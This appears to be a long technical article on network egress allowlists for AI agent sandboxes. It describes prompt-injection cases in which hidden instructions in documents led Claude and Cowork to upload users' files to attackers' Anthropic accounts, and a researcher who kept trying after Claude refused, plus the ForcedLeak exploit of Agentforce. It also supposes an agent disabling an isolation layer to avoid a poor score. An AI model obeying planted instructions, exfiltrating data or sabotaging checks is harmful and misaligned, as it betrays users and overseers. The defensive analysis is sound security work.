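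The order of the rules matters for tasks in the programming language Go. The public service that supplies Go libraries also supplies later versions of the project the agent is supposed to repair, and copies held by other owners. The researchers put rules denying those paths before the preset that allows the service, so the agent can download the other libraries it needs without downloading the answer. A filter that reads only host names would have to allow or refuse the whole service. The audit figures are good evidence that agents will use such routes, but they predate the new policies, so they don't measure how well the policies work.

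*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes enforcement for sandboxes across more than 20 clusters of machines. Each sandbox has its own component that processes its packets and creates new outgoing connections only for traffic the policy permits. The component works the same way for containers with extra isolation and for small virtual machines. Rules can use the destination, the protocol, DNS information and, where necessary, the server's TLS identity.

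Permitted traffic then goes to an egress service shared by all the sandboxes in a cluster. Each connection includes the sandbox's identity and policy information, so the service can apply the right policy and record which sandbox made each request. The service can also redirect package downloads to internal mirrors. simedw handles identity more simply, by putting a short-lived signed token in each run's proxy address. The proxy uses the token to determine which domains and models that run may use.

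### A provider-only allowlist

The smallest useful list for an agent loop inside the sandbox needs only two lines:

```
allow   api.anthropic.com   port 443
deny    everything else
```

Suppose a firewall also blocks every connection except those to the proxy. To send the task to Claude, the agent loop requests a connection to api.anthropic.com on port 443 through the proxy. This matches the first line, so the proxy looks up the address, checks it and forwards the request.

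According to simedw, Claude Code also tries to fetch a configuration file from raw.githubusercontent.com at startup. That host matches only the second line, so the proxy refuses the request. simedw's own proxy immediately returns an error for this request, because Claude Code can hang if it gets an unexpected response. The operator doesn't need to allow GitHub's file host just to start the agent.

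The agent then runs a script that tries to bypass the proxy by connecting directly to an outside server's IP address. The firewall rejects the connection. The proxy never receives the request, so it has no record of it, which is why simedw's firewall logs the packets it drops.

The first line applies to one exact host. In Docker's notation, a rule for example.com doesn't cover api.example.com, and a rule for *.example.com covers the subdomains but not example.com itself. When rules conflict, Docker uses the most specific match, while the policies in *Avalon-M1* depend on the order of the rules, so copying a list from one product to another may change what it permits.

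The names of settings also need checking. Docker's experimental version used "allowlist mode" for a policy that allowed all traffic except to listed destinations, and "denylist mode" for one that denied traffic by default. Someone who chose "allowlist mode" expecting a minimal-egress policy would have let the agent reach most of the internet.

simedw notes that allowing only api.anthropic.com on port 443 still permits every model, operation and credential that the service accepts. With TLS interception, the operator could add a path and method to the first line, so that the loop could call the model but not use the provider's other functions.

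### Checks before the agent starts

A boundary can fail without anyone noticing. While training Avalon-M1's model, Zarov and colleagues discovered that an isolation layer for testing submitted programs had never worked. The isolation software failed in the testing environment, and the testing system ran the programs without warning and with full access to the file system. They found the fault when a server supposedly written in Rust turned out to be launching one written in Python. A network filter could fail in the same way, although this layer wasn't one.

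Davidovich and colleagues test each sandbox before the agent starts. In direct tests, they attempt every forbidden operation and confirm that it fails. In adversarial tests, they try to get around the restrictions, for example by using a raw IP address, a different port or a child process. They also confirm that permitted operations still succeed, because a sandbox with a broken network connection would pass all the direct and adversarial tests.

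If a test fails, the system should refuse to start the agent. Claude Code does this when its sandbox can't start, but only if an administrator has configured it to. For organisations that require sandboxing, Anthropic also recommends a setting that stops Claude from retrying failed commands outside the sandbox.

The timing of a refusal matters too. Zarov and colleagues chose not to stop a test whenever its isolation layer failed, because an agent that expected a poor score could have disabled the layer deliberately to make the test end in an error. An agent can't exploit a check in this way if the check finishes before the agent runs its first command. GitHub uses the same order in Agentic Workflows, where one container sets up the firewall and then launches the agent's container.

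Like Codex cloud, Vercel lets users keep the network open during setup and restrict it before the agent runs. Connections made during setup could remain open after the change. In *Avalon-M1*'s system, the command that changes the policy finishes only when the new rules are active and the proxy has closed every connection made under the old ones. The operator should run the tests after this change, because a test during setup would check rules that no longer apply when the agent starts.

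## Is the model provider's own domain safe to allow?

A provider's domain is safe to allow only if something also checks which account the agent uses and what it asks the provider's servers to do. Anthropic's API customers all connect to api.anthropic.com, so a filter that checks only the destination can let an agent send one customer's files to another. Outside researchers demonstrated this in two of Anthropic's products before the company described a fix in May 2026.

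### The Files API disclosures

In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger looked at which domains claude.ai's code sandbox could reach on its default setting, "Package managers only". He explains in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that the list was short and seemed limited, but its first entry was api.anthropic.com. Anthropic uses that domain to serve both the model and the Files API, which stores files customers upload for later use with Claude.

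Each API request carries a key that identifies a customer's account, and the Files API stores uploaded files in that account. The sandbox's filter checked that a request was going to Anthropic, but not whose key it carried. In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document, and instructions planted in the document led Claude to copy the user's last conversation into an account Rehberger controlled. Each file could be up to 30 MB, and an attacker could upload more than one.

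Rehberger's first attempt worked, but Claude then refused the planted instructions for some time, and a readable key seemed to make refusal especially likely. He eventually found a version that Claude would follow. Anthropic later wrote that its model-level defences couldn't help against the same weakness in Cowork because there was nothing anomalous for them to catch. Rehberger's experience suggests the model could sometimes detect the attack, but not reliably enough to stop someone who kept trying.

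Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October through HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies. An hour later he was told that it was out of scope because it was a model safety issue. He argued that it was a security vulnerability because the fault was in the default network configuration. On 30 October, according to Embrace The Red, Anthropic confirmed that such reports are in scope and that his had been closed because of a process error. The classification matters because a company will try to train the model to refuse if it sees a model safety issue, but will change the filter if it sees a network vulnerability.

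Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same weakness in Cowork. The security company gave Cowork a folder of confidential property files and a document with hidden instructions. Cowork sent a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers to another Anthropic account without asking for approval. This test used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route.

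PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's report but had not fixed the problem. Anthropic advised Cowork users to keep sensitive files away from it and watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people, many of them with no technical background, to let Cowork organise their desktops.

Anthropic's own account, published in May 2026, describes an unnamed third party's disclosure that closely matches PromptArmor's. The egress proxy let the files through because their destination, api.anthropic.com, was on the allowlist. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company wrote. The virtual machine and the other established isolation software worked, but the allowlist proxy, which Anthropic had built itself, failed.

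### What a single domain permits

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a list of domains that Claude could safely connect to. It now suggests treating each entry as a capability grant that permits every function reachable through that domain. By allowing api.anthropic.com, the company had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The functions that a model provider may offer at its domain, or through the same connection, show how much such a grant can include:

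| Function | What it could permit | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Sending text to another customer's account | Accepting only the session's own credential |
| Storing files | Copying whole files to another customer's account | The same check, or blocking file storage |
| Fetching web content from the provider's servers | Contacting sites that the sandbox's filter would refuse | Blocking the headers or options that turn it on |
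| Relaying connectors | Reading from or writing to services the user has connected | Removing connectors and narrowing their permissions |

Rehberger first considered using the chat function to send data to an attacker's account, then found that file storage worked better. Text sent through chat would be useful to an attacker only if the provider let the account's owner read it later, whereas file storage is designed to let customers retrieve what they upload.

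Server-side fetching needs a separate limit. The provider's servers retrieve a page or file from an address in the request, so the sandbox never connects to that address and its allowlist doesn't apply. An attacker could use this to bring in hostile content or to send data out in the request. Checking which account made the request wouldn't help, because the agent could use the user's own credentials.

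Connectors can also use the provider's channel. Anthropic explains that connector traffic in Claude Code on the web goes through its servers, over the same connection that stays open when network access is set to "None". Anthropic warns in *Claude Code on the web* that this connection "may allow data to exit the VM".

The capability-grant view fits these examples well, although Anthropic overstates slightly when it calls every reachable function an attack surface. A function that only lists the available models is of little use to an attacker. An operator can check who could receive data through each function and what it could return, then block the functions the agent doesn't need.

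### Tying requests to the session

Anthropic's fix for Cowork is a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which uses TLS interception to read requests to Anthropic's API. Each virtual machine gets its own session token with narrow permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's other credentials. The proxy passes only requests that carry this token, and it blocks request headers that would turn on server-side fetching.

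If planted instructions now tell Claude to upload a file with an attacker's key, the proxy rejects the request. If Claude uses the virtual machine's own token instead, the attacker's account doesn't receive the file. Rehberger had proposed much the same remedy in October 2025, suggesting that the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because a request's origin can be determined only there. An attacker's key is valid, so Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request that carries it from a request by any other customer's program. If the servers rejected every request without a Cowork token, they would cut off all the customers who use the API in other ways. In principle, Anthropic could give Cowork a separate domain that accepts only session tokens and put that domain on the allowlist instead of the general one.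 The servers could then do the checking.

The fix has weaknesses. It is another custom proxy, and Anthropic's main lesson from the incident was that custom components are often the weakest. It also runs in the same virtual machine as the agent's code. Anthropic says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if an agent gained root access, while the other four depend on the virtual machine's own kernel. An agent with root access could presumably interfere with the proxy, so the proxy's protection depends on the agent remaining an ordinary user. In its account, Anthropic reports no tests of the fix and doesn't say whether claude.ai's code sandbox, where Rehberger found the weakness, received the same check.

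In October 2026, Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic described a newer version of Cowork that runs the virtual machine in the cloud instead of on the user's computer, with a separate sandbox for each session (Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). In the quoted description, he doesn't explain how these sandboxes reach the API. But if Anthropic runs the network around them, it could identify a sandbox's traffic from outside and move the check out of reach of the agent's code.

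The GitHub proxy in Claude Code on the web is already an outside check of this kind. According to Anthropic, it allows API requests only for repositories attached to the session. If a setup script requests a release file from any other repository, the proxy refuses, even though the request is still to GitHub. The same principle would work for a model provider, with a proxy that allows requests only for the user's account.

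### Single-endpoint gateways

An operator who can't change the provider's software can put a gateway between the sandbox and the provider. The gateway exposes a single address that accepts model requests, and the provider's domain stays off the allowlist. The relay in SplitBench works on this principle, and NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* describes a more detailed version in OpenShell.

In OpenShell, a program in the sandbox sends its model request to a local address, inference.local. The gateway removes any key the program supplied, adds the operator's key, sets the model the operator chose and forwards the request. Even if planted instructions include an attacker's key, that key never reaches the provider.

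The gateway limits functions as well as accounts. For Anthropic, it accepts only requests to the Messages function, which runs the model, and denies everything else, including file storage. For providers with an API like OpenAI's, it accepts requests for a few kinds of generation, for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and for the list of models. Cowork's proxy, as Anthropic describes it, checks the token and certain headers but doesn't restrict the sandbox to one function.

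NVIDIA's OpenShell forwards only two of the sandbox's headers to Anthropic, but one of them, anthropic-beta, lets a program request features that Anthropic is still testing. The operator should check whether any of those features let Anthropic's servers contact other sites. OpenShell strips this header from requests sent to Claude through Google's Vertex AI. A gateway that checks only paths and headers may also miss options in the request body. If the provider lets a program turn on web access there, the operator has to inspect the body or disable the feature for the account.

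A gateway is only effective if the sandbox cannot bypass it. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell checks a direct request to api.anthropic.com only against the network policy, like any other outbound request. Because the default policy lets Claude Code reach Anthropic directly, an operator who sets up inference.local should remove that permission and then confirm that a direct request fails.

All the sandboxes on an OpenShell gateway share one provider and one model. This is simpler than issuing a token for each session, but if the operator suspects one sandbox and revokes the shared key, every other sandbox on the gateway loses the model too.

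### Removing the provider from the list

When the agent loop runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox's allowlist can omit the provider's domain. A planted instruction may still cause the agent to run an upload command, but the filter blocks the connection regardless of which account's key the command uses. This protects better than a session check or a gateway, which must distinguish good requests to the provider from bad ones. The operator still has to limit the loop's connectors and web search separately.

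Anthropic doesn't say whether it removed api.anthropic.com from Cowork's allowlist after moving the loop out of the virtual machine. An operator who makes the same move should check for leftover entries, because they still allow traffic after they are no longer needed.

Some projects include code that calls a model. If an agent is asked to test a chatbot that calls Claude, for example, the test will fail without access to a model. A gateway suits this case because it can supply the model without exposing the provider's other functions or a real key.

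### Other providers and sandboxes

An operator can't assume that another provider, or another company's sandbox, limits requests to the user's account. Docker's "Balanced" preset, for example, allows AI provider APIs as a group, along with package managers, code hosts and other common services. A rule that names only a host treats every account on that host the same, whichever company runs it.

Anthropic's fix is a check that runs in Cowork's virtual machine because the API's servers can't make it. Anyone who runs Claude in a different sandbox and allows api.anthropic.com therefore needs their own check. The same weakness could affect any provider that lets customers store data and retrieve it later, if the sandbox accepts keys from other accounts.

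Operators can use two of their own accounts to test whether a sandbox restricts provider traffic to the session's account. From inside the sandbox, they send a harmless request with the session's normal credential, then repeat it with a key from the second account. If both requests succeed, the sandbox doesn't enforce that restriction, and data could reach a stranger's account through the provider's domain. Operators should repeat the test after updates. They should also test file storage and server-side fetching separately, because a sandbox that blocks other accounts can still permit functions the agent doesn't need.

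### Is a one-entry list safe enough?

Embrace The Red warned that users might wrongly assume the default "Package managers only" setting is secure. The warning was reasonable, because the label didn't mention the provider's API, and users couldn't tell from the label or the length of the list that the sandbox could send files to other customers. PromptArmor similarly wrote that the API "flies under the radar as trusted". People have less reason to question the company that already runs their agent than an unfamiliar domain.

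Still, one domain is far easier to secure than many. An operator can study a single API's functions, route all model requests through one gateway and test the result in an afternoon. The provider can help by issuing session tokens, as Anthropic did for Cowork, where it controlled both the virtual machine and the API. An operator who allows 202 domains would have to examine services from many companies. Most of those companies have no part in running the agent, and some of the services may have similar weaknesses.

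Someone still has to do this work, though a short list makes it manageable. In January 2026, nearly eleven weeks after Anthropic had accepted that Rehberger's report was in scope, access to api.anthropic.com alone was still enough to get files out of Cowork. Until operators have confirmed that the sandbox checks accounts and restricts functions, they should treat the provider's address as a multi-tenant domain, where many unrelated customers can publish content or receive data. A sandbox that can reach such a domain shouldn't hold files that the operator can't risk leaking to another customer.

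## How can one judge whether another domain can be trusted?

People may call a domain trusted because a reputable organisation controls it, because strangers can't publish anything on it, or because strangers can't receive data through it. A domain can meet one condition and fail the other two, so an operator should check each separately before adding it to an agent's allowlist.

### Control, publishing and receiving

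The owner of a domain receives everything the agent sends there and decides what to send back. If other people can publish on the domain, they can leave malicious instructions or software for the agent to find. If other people can receive data through it, they can steal private files by planting instructions anywhere the agent reads, including in a document the user supplies.

A reputable owner is evidence only that the domain is under trustworthy control. GitHub, a well-known company, controls github.com, but anyone with an account can post code there, and anyone can view public projects. Well-known services can even create more exposure than obscure ones, because the largest have millions of customers, any of whom might publish something harmful or receive stolen data, while an obscure company's server may have no other users.

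Domains that could give an agent malicious content don't always let it send data to strangers, and vice versa. Sentry, one of the monitoring services on Anthropic's default list, collects error reports from its customers' programs. An agent has little reason to read anything there, but a stranger could open an account and collect whatever the agent sent to that account. If a software archive's staff reviewed every contribution by hand, the agent might still download a malicious library that they had missed, but it couldn't use the archive to pass a file to a stranger.

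The contents of the sandbox determine which of these risks matters more. If the sandbox holds nothing private, the operator can worry mainly about what the agent downloads. If it holds customer records, a domain through which the agent could send strangers even a few lines of text may be too dangerous to allow.

An operator can check the software that fetches content and still not know who wrote that content. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and then loads a poisoned README (a project's introductory file) straight into the model's context.

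### PromptArmor's four questions

PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives operators four questions to ask about the risk of data theft. Each question identifies a different kind of risky domain but misses some cases.

| Question about the domain | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the service give customers their own addresses, which they can monitor? | Cloud domains on which a stranger can rent a server | Services where all customers share one address |
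| Could the agent write to the service with an attacker's key? | File storage, code hosts and other services with accounts | Writes that need no key, or that use the user's own key |
| Could the agent submit content to a place that the attacker controls? | Online forms and shared folders | Services that let outsiders see traces of ordinary requests |
| Does an untrusted party control the domain? | Personal websites and unknown companies | Reputable owners who later lose the domain |

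An operator would have caught the leak from Claude Cowork by asking about an attacker's key, but not by asking about customers' own addresses, because Anthropic's API customers all share one address. An operator therefore needs to ask all four questions, even about a company that has already passed some of them.

An attacker doesn't always need to supply a key. In the GitHub case that Willison described, the connector used its own permissions to publish private code where the attacker could read it. Operators should therefore extend the question to any key the agent can use, including the user's own.

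The ownership question concerns the owner's record. PromptArmor would keep an individual's personal website off the allowlist of an agent that handles sensitive data, unless that person has an extensive history of being reputable. This is sensible, but a good history doesn't guarantee that the same person will still own the domain next year.

The four questions don't cover who wrote what the agent will read. PromptArmor addresses this in separate advice about content delivery networks (CDNs), which store and deliver files for many websites. It considers CDNs risky if they may host untrusted content. The agent could fetch an attacker's text and trust it, and malicious code already in the sandbox could contact the attacker's server for further instructions. An operator who used only the four questions might approve a download site that accepts files from anyone, so it makes sense to add a fifth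 question about whether a stranger could have written what the agent will read there.

Most useful services will get a "yes" to at least one question. Refusing them all would leave the allowlist almost empty, so it is often better to narrow the rule for such a service than to refuse it.

### Separating one customer from another

On a multi-tenant domain, a narrower rule helps only if the proxy can read what distinguishes one customer from another, which may be the host name, the path or the credential.

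Some cloud services give each customer a separate host name, such as one ending in cloudapp.azure.com. An operator can allow the exact host name the agent needs, and any filter that reads host names can enforce the rule. GitHub instead puts the names of the owner and the project in the path, after github.com, so the proxy has to decrypt the request to tell one project from another. On Anthropic's API, only the key separates one customer from another, so the proxy has to check the key.

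Some firewalls for agents can apply the path rules needed for GitHub. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* describes one that filters URL paths by intercepting TLS. Coder's *Rules engine documentation* describes another, which lets an operator combine an HTTP method, a domain and a path in one rule. A rule matches every value of any part the operator omits, so a rule that names only github.com allows every project and every method.

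E2B, a supplier of sandboxes, warns in its documentation that allowing even an exact host name on shared infrastructure, such as a CDN or object storage, can also open other destinations on the same endpoint. For stricter isolation, it recommends a dedicated endpoint or a proxy that enforces the restriction.

### What a wildcard admits

A wildcard such as *.example.com is reasonable if one organisation creates all the names it matches, though some may belong to servers the agent doesn't need. It is dangerous if customers can create names under that domain. PromptArmor points out that operators often write *.amazonaws.com to let an agent reach one storage bucket on Amazon's cloud. Anyone, including an attacker, can rent a bucket there, and the wildcard will match its name too.

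The remedy is to write out the full name of the one bucket or server, but not every product treats an exact name as Docker does. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, according to the *Network Configuration Guide*, `example.com` matches subdomains just as `*.example.com` does, so an operator can allow them without typing an asterisk.

This makes some presets hard to judge by reading them. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" list for Codex includes azure.com, where Microsoft's customers can get their own subdomains. OpenAI doesn't specify in its description of the list whether an entry covers subdomains. An operator can find out by allowing a domain and then requesting a harmless page on one of its subdomains.

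### The Public Suffix List

The Public Suffix List identifies some of the domains on which a wildcard is unsafe. A public suffix is the part of a domain name that the registrant doesn't control. For example, co.uk is a public suffix because unrelated people register names under it. Browsers have to recognize public suffixes because a website that could set a cookie for all of co.uk would affect every other site registered there. Each registry has its own policy, so software can't identify public suffixes by a general rule. Mozilla volunteers therefore maintain the list with help from the registries.

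ICANN's guide *The Public Suffix List* (2020) explains that the list has two sections, one for top-level domains and one, called private, for other domains. A company can ask to join the private section if it issues subdomains to what the list's maintainers call "mutually-untrusting parties", as a multi-tenant domain does when its customers have separate host names.

Some network firewalls already use the list to check egress rules. They reject *.github.io, where GitHub's users publish their own websites, but permit *.github.com, where GitHub controls the names. The firewall removes the asterisk from a proposed wildcard and looks for the remainder on the list. It should also look for listed subdomains of that remainder, because if customers.example.com were a public suffix, *.example.com would admit all the customers under it, even if example.com weren't on the list.

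If a name is on the Public Suffix List, that is good evidence against allowing a wildcard for it. A name's absence proves little, because only a domain's owner can request an entry in the private section and the maintainers generally decline small or experimental projects. They also say that the list isn't meant to indicate security or trust. The list usually changes a few times a week, so a firewall that relies on a copy has to update that copy regularly.

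The list also doesn't distinguish between customers who share a host name. The maintainers describe *.github.com as a safe wildcard, which is true by their standard because strangers can't register names under it. But strangers can open accounts and publish projects on github.com itself.

### Six domains assessed

npm's registry supplies JavaScript libraries, and an agent may need it to build or test a project. Anyone with a free account can publish a package there. PromptArmor warns that planted instructions could make an agent publish private data in a package that the attacker can read. An attacker can also publish a malicious library and wait for an agent to install it. An installer normally needs only registry.npmjs.org, so the operator can leave out npm's website, npmjs.com, and the wildcard *.npmjs.org that appears in Docker's sample policies. A rule that permits only downloads would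 prevent the agent from publishing, but would not keep malicious libraries out.

GitHub has the same weaknesses on a larger scale. An agent could copy private data to a public project or to a gist, a short text or code file that users can share. PromptArmor adds that an attacker could keep updating a GitHub page with new instructions for an agent that has already followed the first ones. A rule that lets the agent read only one project's path excludes most of this content. That path may still include bug reports filed by strangers, so the model has to handle untrusted text.

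Google Docs and Google Forms share the host docs.google.com, so an operator who allows it for a company's own documents also gives the agent access to forms. Anyone can create a form and collect the answers. According to PromptArmor, the answers can be sent in the URL of an ordinary page request, so restricting the agent to GET requests doesn't prevent a leak. If the agent needs only a few documents, the operator can copy them into the sandbox and leave the domain off the list.

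A wildcard over a cloud provider's domain is the easiest of the six to judge, because the provider rents names and servers to strangers. PromptArmor gives `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.blob.core.windows.net` and `*.cloudapp.azure.com` as examples. An operator should refuse all three and allow the exact host the task requires. If that host serves many customers, the proxy will also need to check the path or the credential.

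A single-purpose API, such as one that returns exchange rates, can be a much better candidate. If it stores nothing for its customers and publishes only its own data, an outside attacker has no obvious way to collect the agent's data through it. The owner still receives every query, so the operator has to trust the owner with anything the agent might put in one. The operator should also check whether customers can view a log of their requests. If they can, an attacker could give the agent the attacker's own API key and later read the queries the agent made with it. A proxy that attaches the operator's key would prevent this.

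An internal host that no outsider can reach would pass all four of PromptArmor's questions but can still be unsafe. A company's database of support requests, for example, may hold text written by customers, which can contain planted instructions. The host may also send email or copy records to a public site, which could leak data. And an agent that can write to the database can damage it without sending data anywhere. Anthropic notes that an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more broadly than one that can change a live system. For a service on the user's own machine, Docker advises naming the port in the rule. The same precaution suits other internal hosts because one machine may run several services.

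| Domain | Verdict | Main reason | Narrowest useful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm's registry | Allow when a task needs new packages | Anyone can publish or download a package | registry.npmjs.org on port 443, downloads only |
| GitHub | Don't allow the whole site if the sandbox holds private data | Strangers can publish content and receive uploads | Read-only access to one project's path |
| docs.google.com | Refuse | Anyone can collect data through a form | None by host name; copy the documents into the sandbox |
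| A cloud wildcard, such as *.amazonaws.com | Refuse | Any customer can obtain a matching name | The exact host, with a path or credential check if customers share it |
| A single-purpose API | Usually allow | Only the owner should receive the queries | One host and path, with the operator's own key |
| An internal host | Allow for a specific task | The agent could damage it or read planted text | One host and port, with a read-only account |

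These verdicts assume the agent reads some untrusted text. An operator could reasonably allow all of GitHub if the sandbox is disposable and holds only public code.

### How trust expires

A domain that an operator correctly judged trustworthy can become unsafe later. The simplest cause is an expired registration. If a company doesn't renew its domain, someone else can eventually buy it, and every allowlist that contains it will then permit connections to the new owner.

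Someone else can gain control of a subdomain while the company keeps the main domain. Suppose a company points help.example.com at a site it rents from a hosting service, then cancels the site and forgets to remove the DNS entry. Another customer of the hosting service may be able to claim the abandoned address and control what appears at help.example.com. A wildcard for *.example.com would admit that subdomain even if no agent had ever used it, which is another reason to list exact names.

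A service can also change without changing owners. Anthropic distinguishes between local and remote tools. An operator can read a local tool's code and pin its version, so it won't change unnoticed, but the company behind a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after approval. A website's owner can do the same. A documentation site that only publishes pages today might add comments or file uploads next month, and the operator's allowlist would automatically cover them.

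Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory. It recommends treating connectors from elsewhere as untrusted and testing them first on fake data, where a malicious tool can do little harm. This test can expose a tool that is already malicious, but it can't show how the tool will behave after it changes.

### ForcedLeak

Noma Security found an expired domain on Salesforce's list of trusted domains in July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the weakness, which Noma named ForcedLeak, affected organisations that combined a web form for potential customers with Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Text that strangers entered in the form was saved to the organisation's customer database. When an employee asked the agent about such an entry, the agent could follow instructions hidden in it and put other customers' data in the address of an image.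 Loading the image would send the data to whoever ran the server at that address.

Salesforce's Content Security Policy (CSP) should have blocked the image. A CSP is a set of rules that a website sends to browsers, and it can limit where a page loads images, scripts and other material from. But Willison explains in *ForcedLeak* that the policy still included a wildcard for my-salesforce-cms.com after that domain had expired. The researchers registered the domain, which had been on sale for as little as $5, and received the leaked data in their server logs.

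The weakness scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The Hacker News describes a demonstration by researchers and mentions no theft by criminals. But anyone who had noticed the expired domain could have bought it, and the entry would have been easy to overlook in a review because it resembled Salesforce's other domains.

Salesforce regained control of the domain and, according to Willison, audited and corrected the policy. It also began to enforce Trusted URLs, an allowlist that stops its agents from producing links to unapproved destinations. Recovering the domain closed that route, and the allowlist also covered links to domains the policy had never listed.

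The expired domain may not have been the only weak entry. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a forum post that reproduces Noma's report, shows that the policy also allowed images from `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.cloudinary.com`. By PromptArmor's reasoning, an attacker could have rented a matching address on Amazon's cloud without waiting for a domain to expire. Noma's report doesn't test this, but checking registration dates alone would probably have left the list too broad.

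The replacement allowlist requires the same judgement. PromptArmor advises Salesforce customers to avoid wildcards in Trusted URLs that cover sites with user-generated content. But Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses all of docs.google.com as its example of an address to trust. That entry has no wildcard, yet the host serves strangers' forms as well as the company's own documents.

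### Earlier evidence from browsers

Almost a decade before ForcedLeak, researchers at Google found that many allowlists of reputable hosts gave little protection against cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone gets their own script to run in another website's page (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016, *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*). They studied Content Security Policy (CSP), which a site can use to list the hosts from which its pages may load scripts. If an attacker inserts a reference to a script on any other host, the browser should refuse to load it.

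The researchers searched a Google index of about 106 billion web addresses and found policies on more than 1.6 million hosts. After removing duplicates, they had 26,011 distinct policies. They then checked these automatically for four faults: allowing scripts written directly in the page, failing to restrict browser plug-ins, allowing scripts from any host, and listing a host with a function that an attacker could use to run code.

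To find the unsafe hosts, the researchers searched the index for two common features. JSONP returns data as a script and lets the requester choose part of the code. AngularJS is a programming library that treats certain text on a page as code to execute. These features became dangerous when another website put the host on its allowlist, but they did no direct harm to the host itself, so its owner usually had no reason to remove them.

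Of all the policies, 75.81% listed at least one unsafe host. Among the 2,437 strictest policies, which avoided the more obvious mistakes, the share was still 41.65%. The researchers consider these figures a lower bound because their automated search covered only some of the possible weaknesses. They could bypass 94.72% of all policies, but that figure overstates the case against allowlists because 84.38% of the policies permitted scripts written directly in the page, which would defeat even a perfect list of hosts.

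Fourteen of the fifteen hosts that appeared most often on the lists were unsafe, two of them only if the policy also permitted a risky way of running text as code. The fifteen included domains belonging to Google, Facebook and the Russian company Yandex. A website owner who chose hosts by reputation would have had good reason to include them.

The length of the list mattered too. The researchers describe very short lists as "still quite safe", but at the median length of 12 hosts they could bypass 94.8% of policies. Sites with long lists may also have been careless in other ways, so length may not account for the whole difference. But each extra host gives an attacker another set of functions to search, and one unsafe host is enough to bypass the policy.

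Google had the same trouble with its own lists. In 2015, the company introduced a script allowlist for Google Maps Activities, a web application with four million monthly users. Developers had to make five major changes to the list that year to keep up with the application and the services it used. It grew to 15 long paths, at least one of which still led to an unsafe function.

### How far the comparison applies to agents

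An agent's allowlist can fail for the same reasons. Operators recognise the names of large hosts but can't examine every function on them. The companies that run those hosts have no reason to remove a function that serves their customers well. For example, npm's registry is designed to let strangers publish packages.

The percentages don't apply to egress allowlists, because a script allowlist controls which code enters a page, while an egress allowlist is mainly meant to control where data can go. JSONP and AngularJS helped attackers by letting them run code. An agent already runs code, so an attacker instead needs a host that can receive the data, and Weichselbaum and colleagues didn't count how many of the listed hosts could do that.

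An agent can also do more with an allowed host than a script reference on a web page can. It can log in with a key from instructions planted by an attacker, upload a file, and try another method if the first one fails. An allowlist that was adequate for loading images or scripts could therefore be much too permissive for an agent.

In other respects, an agent's operator has an easier job. A website has to work for all its visitors, but an operator can give each agent a short list that suits one task. Path rules can also work better. Browsers don't enforce a CSP's path restrictions after a redirect, to protect users' privacy, so a redirect from one listed host can lead to a forbidden path on another. An egress proxy that decrypts traffic can check the full path of all requests, including those that follow a redirect.

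Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that websites should stop relying on lists of hosts to control scripts and recommended using nonces instead. A nonce is an unpredictable, single-use value that the site attaches to each script it approves. An attacker who can't guess it can't run another script, even from a familiar host. The closest equivalent for an agent is the session token that Anthropic introduced for Cowork, because the proxy checks the token as well as the destination. But this works only for services that use credentials and whose traffic the operator can inspect. Many public websites require no credentials, so an operator who allows one still has to judge the host and its functions.

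## How are domains added on demand?

An operator usually adds a domain after the sandbox has blocked a request to it. Someone asks for access, and if it is approved, the new rule applies until it expires or someone removes it.

### From a refusal to a rule

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an optional feature of OpenShell that lets the agent itself ask for access:

1. A program in the sandbox makes a request that the policy doesn't permit, and OpenShell refuses it. For web requests it can read, OpenShell returns the host, port, method and path, the program responsible, and directions for requesting access.
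2. The agent checks the current policy, drafts a rule and submits it through an address that works only inside the sandbox.
3. OpenShell holds the draft until a developer, working outside the sandbox, approves or rejects it.
4. After an approval, OpenShell loads the rule into the running sandbox and the agent can retry its request. After a rejection, the agent receives the developer's reason and can propose a narrower rule or stop.

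In NVIDIA's example, an agent needs to update the documentation of one GitHub project. The draft allows one program, gh, to use one method, PUT, on that project's documentation folder. If the agent had asked for more, the developer could have rejected the draft and told the agent to limit it to that folder.

The agent also submits a reason for its request, but under NVIDIA's approach the developer approves only the rule. This is sensible because an agent that has read planted instructions may give a convincing reason for a harmful rule. An approved host name can't lead to an internal address unless the developer permits that address separately. OpenShell logs the refusal, the proposal, the decision and the loading of the rule, so a reviewer can trace how a domain got onto the list.

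NVIDIA leaves the feature off by default. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about programs that request changes to their own permissions. Their warning applies here because a manipulated agent could use each rejection to work out what the developer will accept.

### Who decides

The quickest way to add a domain is to ask the user. In Claude Code's sandbox, the first command that needs a new domain triggers a prompt. The user knows the task and can answer in seconds. But according to Anthropic, approval adds the host to the user's allowed list, so a hasty approval can affect later work too.

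NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs agents in OpenShell sandboxes, has a safer default. According to NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, an approved destination remains available only until the sandbox stops. To keep it available longer, the operator has to edit the policy file or apply a preset.

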